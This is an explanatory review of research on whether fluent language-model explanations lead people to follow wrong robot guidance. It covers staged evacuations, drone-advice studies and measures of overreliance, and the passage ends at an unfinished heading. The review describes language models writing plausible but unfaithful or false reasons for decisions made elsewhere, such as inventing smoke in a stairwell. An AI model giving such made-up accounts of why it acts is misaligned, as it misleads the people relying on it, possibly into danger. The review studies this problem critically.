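# Do fluent language-model explanations make people overtrust robots that give guidance?

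## What exactly is the question, and how could overtrust be measured?

Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. The classic cases involve aircraft and ships. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship ran aground. The same worry now extends to robots that guide people through buildings and to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that write fluent prose in reply to a request. A robot that speaks through a language model can give a fluent reason for a wrong instruction as easily as for a right one. The question is whether such reasons make people follow wrong safety instructions more often, and whether the robot's physical presence strengthens the effect.

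Suppose a fire alarm goes off in an office, and a new employee steps into a corridor with a stairwell at each end and sees no smoke. A robot in the corridor announces, "Please take the west stairs. The sensors in the east stairwell have detected smoke." The second sentence is clear and relevant but false, because the smoke is in the west stairwell and the east one is safe. If the robot had said only the first sentence, it would have given a bare instruction, with no reason attached. The second sentence is an explanation, meaning a stated reason why the instruction is right, whether or not that reason reflects how the system chose the instruction.

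The case is invented, but engineers are already designing robots for evacuations. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) starts from a July 2025 fire that killed ten residents of an assisted living facility in Massachusetts. The robot it describes holds doors open and carries equipment to responders but gives no directions. According to *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), one risk of giving robots an authoritative role in a crisis is that people will blindly follow a malfunctioning robot into danger. The paper favors robots that keep out of the way.

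### Where the spoken reason comes from

The common design is a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the employee's "Which way out?" into text. The robot's software sends that text to a language model along with a prompt, the developers' standing instructions, and the model generates a reply. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026) point out in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* that this chain is slow (recent systems on Pepper, a humanoid robot, took roughly four to nine seconds to respond) and loses the speaker's tone of voice. Their own software uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces sound and fits its intonation and pacing to the content. That removes some of the awkwardness that might otherwise remind a listener that a machine is talking.

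The model has only the information about the building that other software puts into its input, and no step in this chain has inspected a stairwell. In the Pepper system, the camera takes a picture when a user's request, the model's own output or an event such as a blocked path calls for one, and a touch on the robot's hand reaches the model as a short text message. Separate software can choose the route. *Y-BotFrame* (2026), a framework for four-legged robot assistants, has one module for conversation and another that locates the robot and plans its path. A language model chooses which module to call.

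So an ordinary fault is enough to cause the stairwell failure. Suppose the route planner works from an old map that shows the east stairs as closed for repairs, and it returns "west stairs". The language model receives that result, news of the alarm and a standing instruction to give people reasons, but it does not receive the map. Smoke is an obvious reason to avoid a staircase during a fire, so the model writes a sentence about smoke. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of this type as one that writes reasons after being given the decision. The paper is about models that account for human choices, but the description fits a model that explains a robot planner's choices just as well.

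Giving the language model more information about what the robot sees and does narrows the gap between its explanations and the robot's behaviour. The robot guide dog in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) gives its language model the full planned route, the next few metres of path and what the robot has perceived, and limits each reply to eight words. In *Ludi0.1* (2026), a single model handles images and text and calls the speech and navigation tools itself, while the software keeps a shared record of what the robot saw, did and said. Either design makes a false sentence about smoke less likely, because the model can at least access the relevant facts.

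A robot can have information available without using it to choose an action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) considers models that write out their reasoning and then produce a movement. The text can agree with the movement at every step even if the model computes the movement without using the text, in which case the text is a rationalization. Checking that the two match can therefore catch some bad explanations, but it can't confirm that an explanation is accurate. A stronger test is to change the robot's input. If the robot really avoids the east stairs because of smoke, removing the smoke reading should change where it sends people.

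### Plausible, faithful, true

Fluency here means how smooth and easy to take in an explanation is, whether or not it is true. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, set out the standard vocabulary. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the listener, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the advice. They doubt that models explain themselves faithfully, partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it produced the answer. They also warn that when the stakes are high, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation.

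An unfaithful explanation can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what the same models will do in related cases. A robot's stated reason may therefore carry information about how it decides, but the listener cannot tell when it does.

Whether an explanation is true is separate from whether it is faithful. Suppose a broken detector reports smoke in the east stairwell, the planner avoids that stairwell because of the report, and the robot cites the smoke. That explanation is faithful but false. Now suppose the planner sends everyone east by default, and the language model adds that there is smoke in the west stairwell. If there happens to be smoke there, the explanation is true but unfaithful, because the smoke played no part in the planner's choice. The employee can judge only how plausible the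 explanation sounds, and perhaps check part of it by looking through a glass door or smelling the air.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on the system's advice. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because time pressure, effort and other constraints also affect what people do. An employee who doubts the robot may still follow its directions west because the alarm is loud and everyone else is heading that way, while one who trusts it completely may go east because the east stairs are beside her desk.

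A questionnaire about trust after a fire drill cannot establish whether people overtrusted the robot. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Researchers have to record where people go. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) likewise stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour. Here, overreliance means following wrong advice.

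### Counting who follows what

Suppose researchers stage the alarm many times with harmless smoke and deliberately have the robot send some participants to the safe stairwell and others to the smoky one. R is the share of right instructions that people follow, and W is the share of wrong instructions that they follow. W measures overreliance. Discrimination, how well people tell right advice from wrong, is R minus W. It is zero for people who obey every instruction and also for people who ignore them all.

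W alone can mislead, as these invented figures show:

| Invented example | R | W | R − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Explanation A | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Explanation B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Both explanations raise W, so more people walk into the smoke when the robot is wrong. Explanation A raises R by three times as much, and people distinguish good instructions from bad ones better than they did without it. Explanation B mostly makes people more likely to follow any instruction, good or bad. A study that staged only wrong instructions would find some harm from each explanation but miss that A also improves people's ability to tell good instructions from bad. Whether A is worth using depends on how often the robot is wrong and how much harm results from taking the wrong stairwell.

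In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer separates signals from noise, to the same pair of numbers. They call following correct advice a hit and following incorrect advice a false alarm. From the hit rate, R, and the false-alarm rate, W, they compute sensitivity, *d′*, and bias, *c*, which is the tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. In the usual form, *d′* = *z*(R) − *z*(W) and *c* = −½[*z*(R) + *z*(W)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the bare instruction in the table, *d′* is about 0.5 and *c* is zero. *d′* is about 1.3 for Explanation A and 0.1 for Explanation B, and *c* is negative for both, which indicates a tendency to accept advice.

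Simple subtraction is easier to read, but it works poorly in any experiment where people follow the robot nearly every time, because R has almost no room to rise. If R goes from 80 to 99 percent while W goes from 50 to 75, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24, although *d′* roughly doubles.

A single score for how many people ended up in the right place is worse, because it can rise when people simply follow the robot more often. Say the robot is right three times out of four, and participants follow 60 percent of its instructions, whether right or wrong. They then choose correctly 55 percent of the time. If they follow 80 percent, still without telling right instructions from wrong ones, the score rises to 65 percent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) raises this point about advice that is usually accurate, and gives separate rates for following correct advice and overriding incorrect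 advice. The second rate is 100 percent minus W.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement with a system does not by itself show reliance, because the person may already have held the same judgement. If 25 in 100 people would have taken the west stairs without any robot, a W of 40 percent overstates the robot's influence. The usual remedy is to ask people for a decision, give the advice and see whether they switch. Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step procedure of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It suits a quiz better than a fire alarm, where stopping people to ask for their first choice would disrupt the evacuation. Researchers can instead measure the baseline in a group that hears no instruction. To measure only what the explanation adds, it is enough to randomly assign people to hear it or not, because the two groups should have similar habits and preferences.

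W can be high even when people don't overtrust the robot. If a robot is right 95 times in 100 and an employee can't check anything, it is sensible for her to follow it every time. Her W is then 100 percent, but she has not trusted it too much. Overtrust is trust beyond what the robot's reliability warrants, so an experiment has to hold reliability fixed and change only the words. If W then rises because of a reason that the language model would have given just as fluently for the other stairwell, people are giving weight to something that isn't evidence of whether the robot is right. Even then, some of them may have trusted a good robot too little beforehand and may now trust it closer to the right amount, which is another reason to report R beside W.

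### Two claims in one

The suspicion about fluent robots contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first part of the claim is that a fluent reason raises W. The test compares people who hear a wrong instruction alone with people who hear the same instruction plus a fluent reason. A difference would show that adding the reason matters, but not whether its fluency matters, because a clumsy reason might have the same effect. Testing fluency separately requires a third group that hears the same reason expressed haltingly or awkwardly.

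Part two is that a fluent reason raises W more when a physical robot speaks it than when a screen or loudspeaker delivers it. This concerns embodied guidance, meaning directions or safety instructions from a robot that is physically in the room. It is a claim about a difference between two differences:

(W with a reason − W without, for the robot) > (W with a reason − W without, for the screen)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving a reason raises W from 30 to 40 percent on a screen and from 50 to 60 percent with a robot. The reason adds ten points in both cases, so part two is false, even though people follow the robot more and W is highest when the robot explains itself. If W instead rose from 50 to 75 percent with the robot, part two would be true. Comparing only a robot and a screen that both give reasons can't distinguish these outcomes. A study needs all four conditions, with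 the robot and the screen each giving advice with and without a reason. No study has yet tested both parts together.

For a fair comparison, the robot and the tablet should also have the same wording, voice, volume and position in the corridor. The software that Studerus and colleagues built for Pepper also runs on ordinary phones and tablets, so the same model with the same prompt could speak from either device. Movement is harder to match, because a robot that rolls towards the west stairs while it talks is repeating its instruction through movement, which a tablet on the wall cannot do.

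## How readily do people follow a wrong robot, and does its physical presence matter?

People will follow a robot's doubtful guidance even when it gives no reason. The best-known demonstration is a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). The more often people obey a robot without an explanation, the less an explanation could increase obedience.

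### A staged fire

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot and, for some participants, deliberately took it into the wrong room and drove it in a circle twice before it found the right one. While the participants sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

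All 26 participants followed the robot. Half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

All 26 people who left the conference room and made a choice followed the robot. However, 30 people started the experiment, as Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports. Two never left the room, and the researchers dropped two others from the study. Counting the two who stayed as not following gives 26 of 28, or 93 percent.

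The same group then tested worse robots on a few people. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Five people who saw this still followed it in the fire, according to Computerworld. In another version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two went in and two stayed beside the robot without evacuating, the Daily Dot reports. So four of the six failed to leave by the safe route they already knew, though only two followed the robot's directions. Two in six is compatible with a true follow rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

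The dark room is the clearest case of a wrong instruction. In the main experiment, the back exit was a real exit, and anyone who thought the robot knew where the fire was had a fair reason to use it. All 26 people got the same instruction, so there is no R to compare with W. The experiment also had no group that faced the smoke without a robot, but this probably matters little. Georgia Tech cites research showing that people tend to leave by the entrance they know and ignore nearer emergency exits, so few would have headed for the back of the building unprompted.

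Other details make the result less dramatic. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had entered by. The rest were not choosing between the robot and an exit they had seen. The experimenters had also told participants beforehand that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Some may have taken the alarm for the next part of the test.

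### The ceiling problem

If every participant follows an instruction given without a reason, W is already 100 percent, and adding a reason cannot raise it. An experimenter who repeated Robinette's fire experiment with a robot that explained itself fluently would probably report that explanations have no effect on overreliance. The result would not support that conclusion, because even a very persuasive explanation would have produced the same number. The experiment could only detect whether explanations make people less likely to follow the robot.

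All 26 people followed the robot, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 87 percent. If each person follows with probability *p*, the chance that all 26 do so is *p*²⁶. At *p* = 0.87 that chance is about 1 in 40, the usual cutoff for a 95 percent confidence interval. For the 13 people who had watched the robot get lost, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 75 percent. The experiment shows that people were still willing to follow the robot after a bad run, but it can't rule out that the bad run would stop a fair number of people from following. A separate navigation-guidance task by Robinette did find a significant loss of trust after a single failure.

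Even at 87 percent, there is little room for an increase. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 87 to 97 percent, researchers would need roughly 110 people who hear only the instruction and another 110 who also hear the reason.

The ceiling also distorts any comparison between a robot and a screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reason raises W from 60 to 80 percent on a screen and from 90 to 97 percent with a robot. The smaller gain with the robot doesn't necessarily mean that its presence weakens explanations, since W could have risen by at most 10 points there.

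People often refuse robots' requests. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. Washburn and colleagues add that when the robot carried a box of cookies, people on their own let it in as often as groups did. The cookies suggested an innocent errand, though they were not an explanation. In a home experiment that Washburn and colleagues also summarise, 27 of 40 people poured orange juice on a plant at a robot's request, and they complied about as often when it had been malfunctioning. In later simulated evacuations, most people followed a crowd rather than the robot.

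In Washburn and colleagues' own experiment, students in a university library followed a delivery robot to a door that read "Emergency Exit Only. Alarm Will Sound." The robot stopped and beeped, but nobody opened the door. This is weak evidence of healthy distrust, because several students did not know what the robot was signaling them to do. One said that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door either. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door concluded that the robot was broken.

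On a different route through the library, the robot stopped near another emergency exit, and the researchers asked afterwards who had noticed the exit. Six of 14 individuals or groups had noticed it when the robot only beeped, compared with none of 6 when the robot spoke. Washburn and colleagues take this as a sign that a more engaging robot narrows people's attention, but with samples this small, chance could explain the difference. If the effect is real, a talking robot could raise W whatever it says, because people listening to it stop looking for exits.

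### Random advice about drone strikes

Some of the best evidence from studies where not everyone followed the robot comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which people flew twelve simulated drone missions. On each mission, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a strike does, and participants reported taking the task seriously.

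The robot's opinion was worthless. It disagreed with the participant half the time, at random, whatever the right answer was.

The robot also gave no reasons for its advice. It introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and it told participants that the decisions were theirs. It then made remarks such as "I think that this image contained an enemy checkmark." If participants stuck to their answer, the robot repeated its disagreement before the decision to fire, without giving them any reason to believe it over their own memory.

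People still often changed their answers when the robot disagreed with them. In the laboratory, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3 percent of disagreements. Online, 423 adults did so in 67.3 percent. When the robot agreed, people changed their answers in only one or two percent of trials. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

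The commonly cited figure, that people let the robot change their minds about two-thirds of the time, combines cases where the robot contradicted a correct memory, and so gave wrong advice, with cases where it contradicted a mistaken memory and happened to be right. It is therefore not a value of W. Participants switched more often when their first answer had been wrong, so they could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. Those who switched had also been less confident in their first answer (about 49 on a 100-point scale, against 66 for those who didn't switch). But most first answers were correct, and switching did far more harm than good.

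The participants overtrusted the robot, because its advice was no better than a coin toss, but their deference is defensible. Nobody told them how they or the robot were scoring, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale). A person who is half guessing does well to defer to a partner who seems more capable. The robot made deference feel sensible just by saying that it could process images and then stating an opinion.

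The online experiment also varied the robot's form. People who saw an animated humanoid with a face and gestures changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements. The figure was 68.9 percent for people who saw a plain machine with cameras that spoke the same lines, and 65.1 percent when that machine displayed its verdict in a text box and made no remarks during the task. Conversation raised the rate by about three points, and the humanlike body did not raise it further.

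*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in the military, is more reassuring. Participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly. People who doubt a robot's moral judgment could also still trust its perception.

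### The robot in the room and the robot on the screen

In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 66 of the students sat two metres from RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height, with the same words and movements. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often people changed their identification or their decision to fire.

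The comparison is well matched but imprecise. In the statistical model for changed identifications, the robot's disagreement has a coefficient of 5.29. Physical presence changes that effect by −0.12, with a 95 percent interval from −1.44 to 1.20. The interval rules out a presence effect nearly as large as the effect of disagreement, but not a modest one in either direction. A modest effect might arise through perceived intelligence, since students rated the present robot as slightly more intelligent than the projected one, and people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

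An older experiment, recounted by Holbrook and colleagues, suggests that physical presence matters when a robot makes an unusual request. Participants moved books around for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it suggested throwing books into the trash, which seemed a bad idea, they were more likely to comply if it was physically present. They also gave the present robot more personal space. Although nobody was in danger, the result deserves weight because a safety instruction that contradicts the exit signs is more like the request to throw books away than like ordinary book-moving.

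In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) studied how long people would keep practising a task when a coach urged them to continue. Sixty people practised finding military vehicles in grainy radar images. Their coach, called Alex, was a human, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a modified Roomba, and was either beside the desk or on live video from the next room. Participants could move on to a test whenever they felt ready, and their screens showed made-up scores that were always just above the pass mark. Each time someone asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, up to four times. By the fourth request, the coach was telling them it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The researchers borrowed the wording from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to keep giving what they believed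 were electric shocks.

With a coach in the room, people carried on for an average of 936 seconds (about 16 minutes) after they first asked to stop, compared with 700 seconds (about 12 minutes) with a coach on video. That is a large difference, about a third more time, but the evidence for it is thin because each of the six conditions had only ten people. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.054), and only just significant (*p* = 0.047) after adjusting for how long each person had practised beforehand. The number of images people examined did not differ reliably. The averages also include people with a human coach, who kept going for about 21 minutes, compared with roughly 10 minutes for either robot. A follow-up with 91 air force cadets had no video condition, but it included Baxter, a robot about six feet tall. The cadets obeyed Baxter no longer than they obeyed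 the small robots.

Physical presence had an effect for book-throwing, a marginal one for radar practice and none for drone images. These differences might just be noise, but they could also reflect the kind of task. *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2016) cites an experiment in which robots influenced people more on physical tasks and virtual agents influenced them more on computer tasks. The three results fit that pattern, since the books were in the room, while the radar images and drone photographs were on a screen, where a robot's body adds little. Evacuations are also physical, so if the pattern holds, experiments with on-screen tasks underestimate the effect of presence in an evacuation. This remains a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways, but someone could test it by giving the same advice about a picture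 and about a door.

In *The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, a robot in the room was also generally more persuasive than the same robot on video or an animated character. The survey assesses the direction of effects without pooling their sizes, so it supports the claim that presence tends to make robots more persuasive but does not show by how much. Persuasion in those experiments also covers much besides wrong advice, including getting people to do what is good for them.

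When a physically present robot gets more compliance, clearer signalling probably isn't the reason. Robinette, Wagner and Howard showed people a guide robot that turned, waved its arms or displayed arrows, and asked them what it was signalling them to do. Some saw an animation, some a video and some the real robot. People understood the signals about equally well in all three formats, except for one design that relied on arm gestures without a display.

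None of these experiments varies whether the advice comes with a reason. Comparisons of language-model agents with and without a body use generated speech, but the scripted studies don't show whether a reason is more persuasive when a physically present robot gives it. If presence does raise W for instructions without reasons, it also leaves less room for W to rise further, which makes any added effect of reasons harder to detect.

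### Expressive robots and visible errors

Some recent evidence suggests that a lifelike robot may protect people from its mistakes, because they turn against it when it errs. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. A hidden operator ran Pepper from a script. For half the men, it made eye contact, nodded and gestured, and for the other half it said the same words without moving. After some small talk, each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking.

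The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper made irrelevant remarks, interrupted, asked the men to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its choices. Its influence on their decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply.

How much of that loss depends on expressiveness is less clear than the headlines suggest. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. In their own, more careful popular account, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. In the expressive group alone, closer coordination between two prefrontal regions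 predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. That chain comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men. The more reliable finding is that people listened less to a robot that was obviously making mistakes.

The faults in the third session were obvious because participants could hear all of them, including the poor quality of the reasons. They didn't need to know anything about desert islands to notice that an argument made no sense. This fits the staged fire, where, according to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. It also fits the library, where everyone who watched a robot bump into a door concluded that it was faulty. People seem to become more cautious about following a robot when they can perceive the fault at the moment they have to decide.

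A good explanation could take that cue away. Nobody in the Pepper experiment heard a sensible, well-delivered reason for a bad recommendation. The tasks could hardly have supplied one, since no ranking of paintings is wrong in the way that sending someone into a smoke-filled stairwell is. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether expressiveness would still count against a robot whose mistake sounds reasonable, though it gives some reason to expect that it wouldn't, at least at first. If a robot nods and looks at an employee while telling her that there is smoke in the east stairwell, she has heard nothing illogical, and the robot has not yet violated her expectations. She learns of the error when she opens the door to the west stairs. Her trust may then collapse, perhaps further than it would have with a motionless robot, but that affects only whether she follows the next instruction.

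## Why would an explanation make people accept advice that is wrong?

Pepper lost much of its influence when it gave bad reasons, but that does not explain why a good-sounding reason would lead people to accept a wrong instruction. Researchers have offered three accounts, drawn mostly from studies of requests between strangers and of software that helps people make decisions. According to the form account, people notice that they have been given a reason but do not weigh its content. According to the effort account, people can weigh a reason but check it only when checking takes little effort relative to what is at stake. According to the verification account, an explanation helps only if it lets people confirm that the answer is right.

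Suppose the robot in the office corridor wrongly sends the employee west and adds one of three reasons. The accounts predict different changes in W, the share of wrong instructions that people follow:

| Reason added | Form account | Cost account | Verification account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because that is the way to go" | W rises | No change | No change |
| "There is smoke in the east stairwell", behind a distant closed door | W rises | No fall, because checking takes too long | No fall, and perhaps a rise |
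| "The light over the east door is red", when she can see that it is green | W rises | W falls | W falls |

If people respond to an explanation's form, the time pressure of an alarm makes overtrust worse by leaving them less attention for the content. If they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, an alarm gives them a reason to skip the check, because time is short, and a reason to make it, because choosing the right stairs is important. If explanations help only by letting people verify the advice, an alarm rules out any check that takes much longer than a glance.

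### The copying machine

The form account is known mostly from a university library experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebic one, "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

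| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Popular retellings usually leave out the result for large favours.

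The jump from 60 to 93 percent amounts to five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the empty reason added 33 points more for the small favour than for the large one, with a standard error of 19 points, so even that difference is uncertain. Folkes ran further copying-machine experiments for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), and two of them failed to reproduce the original result. In another, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening to the reason.

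Langer and colleagues expected people to start thinking when a request takes effort or has an unfamiliar form. A robot's instruction during a fire is unfamiliar, and a mistake could be fatal, so on their theory an empty reason should persuade few people. But a large favour in their library experiment only meant a longer wait, which is very different from danger, and the people asked were not in a hurry, though the experimenter claimed to be. Following a robot may also take less effort than working out an alternative.

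The real reason in the table is more worrying for robot guidance than the placebic one. When the favour was large, "I'm in a rush" raised agreement from 24 to 42 percent (not quite statistically significant), and the person at the machine couldn't check whether it was true. A robot's false sentence about smoke is much closer to "I'm in a rush" than to "because I have to make copies", because it gives information that would matter a great deal if it were true. An employee who listens carefully may therefore be more likely to go the wrong way than one who ignores the reason.

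### Empty and invented reasons from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the copying-machine idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They split 30 people using a prototype nutrition recommender into groups that saw no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a fair-sized difference, and the reported result concerns trust, not reliance.

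An experiment that did track behaviour found no such effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. The researchers then showed them predictions, supposedly from an AI but rigged to be right half the time, and let them change their answers. Half the participants also read explanations the researchers call bogus. To produce these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though that line had mattered most.

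Participants switched to the AI's answer in 8 percent of disagreements, with or without explanations. When the AI was wrong, they switched 7 percent of the time with an explanation and 9 percent without. But people who read the explanations reported slightly more trust, averaging −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. Most of those asked about the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have heard because it worked from the artist, country and lyrics, but nobody remarked on this.

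This experiment has the opposite of the staged fire's ceiling problem. Hardly anyone followed the AI, so there was little chance of showing that explanations reduce reliance, and 80 people are too few to rule out a modest increase. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and most people feel qualified to judge a Eurovision song, whereas an employee in an unfamiliar corridor lacks that confidence. Still, the result shows that plausible reasons don't always persuade people.

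The content of an explanation, and not only its form, affects how people judge a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people work with an image classifier that explained its decisions. Participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This is not very reassuring about language models, though, because they rarely give reasons that make no sense.

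### Beer reviews and law-school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) established the worry that explanations make people accept wrong advice among researchers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than its users, so anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose problems on which the AI was about as good as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 of whom completed each version of the experiment.

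Each participant did one of three tasks: judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for 50 book reviews, or answer 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and some versions also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer.

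Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the AI also explained its answer. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects cancelled out. Because each review had only two possible answers, people were correct when they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. The explanations therefore raised both R, the share of right advice that people followed, and W, the share of wrong advice that they followed.

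The LSAT version is the most similar to getting guidance from a talking robot. In 2020, the researchers couldn't find a program that could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so one of them wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. Language models can now write such arguments on request. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants who read the argument for it did worse than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Some may have switched to a different wrong option, so the drop doesn't measure W directly, but most likely the well-written arguments for wrong answers persuaded people.

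The pattern reversed on book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained were 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. One participant described giving up on the AI's advice after two wrong answers. Someone leaving a burning building would not have 50 attempts in which to learn whether the advice is reliable.

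The comparison in this experiment also differs somewhat from the one that matters for a robot. Even without an explanation, participants could see that the AI was, for instance, only 63 percent sure, which is a reason to be careful, whereas an instruction alone gives no such warning. The paper's significance tests don't cover the split between right and wrong advice, so that part of the result is less secure than the finding about overall accuracy.

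A smaller study did compare explanations with bare advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on loan applications with help from an AI that was right in eight cases out of twelve. People accepted wrong advice (W) 62.0 percent of the time with no explanation, 62.5 percent when the AI listed how much weight it gave to factors such as income, and 70.9 percent when it gave the profit or loss it expected from each choice. Acceptance of right advice (R) rose less, from about 80 percent with no explanation to 84 percent with the expected profit or loss, so discrimination (R minus W) fell from about 18 points to 13.

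The increase in W could be chance (*p* = 0.14). Most of the extra agreement came when the AI forecast a loss. People followed 80.6 percent of those recommendations with an explanation and 70.7 percent without one. Jakubik and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to fear losses more than they value gains. If that is right, mentioning smoke would make a robot's explanation of its route especially persuasive.

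### When checking is cheap

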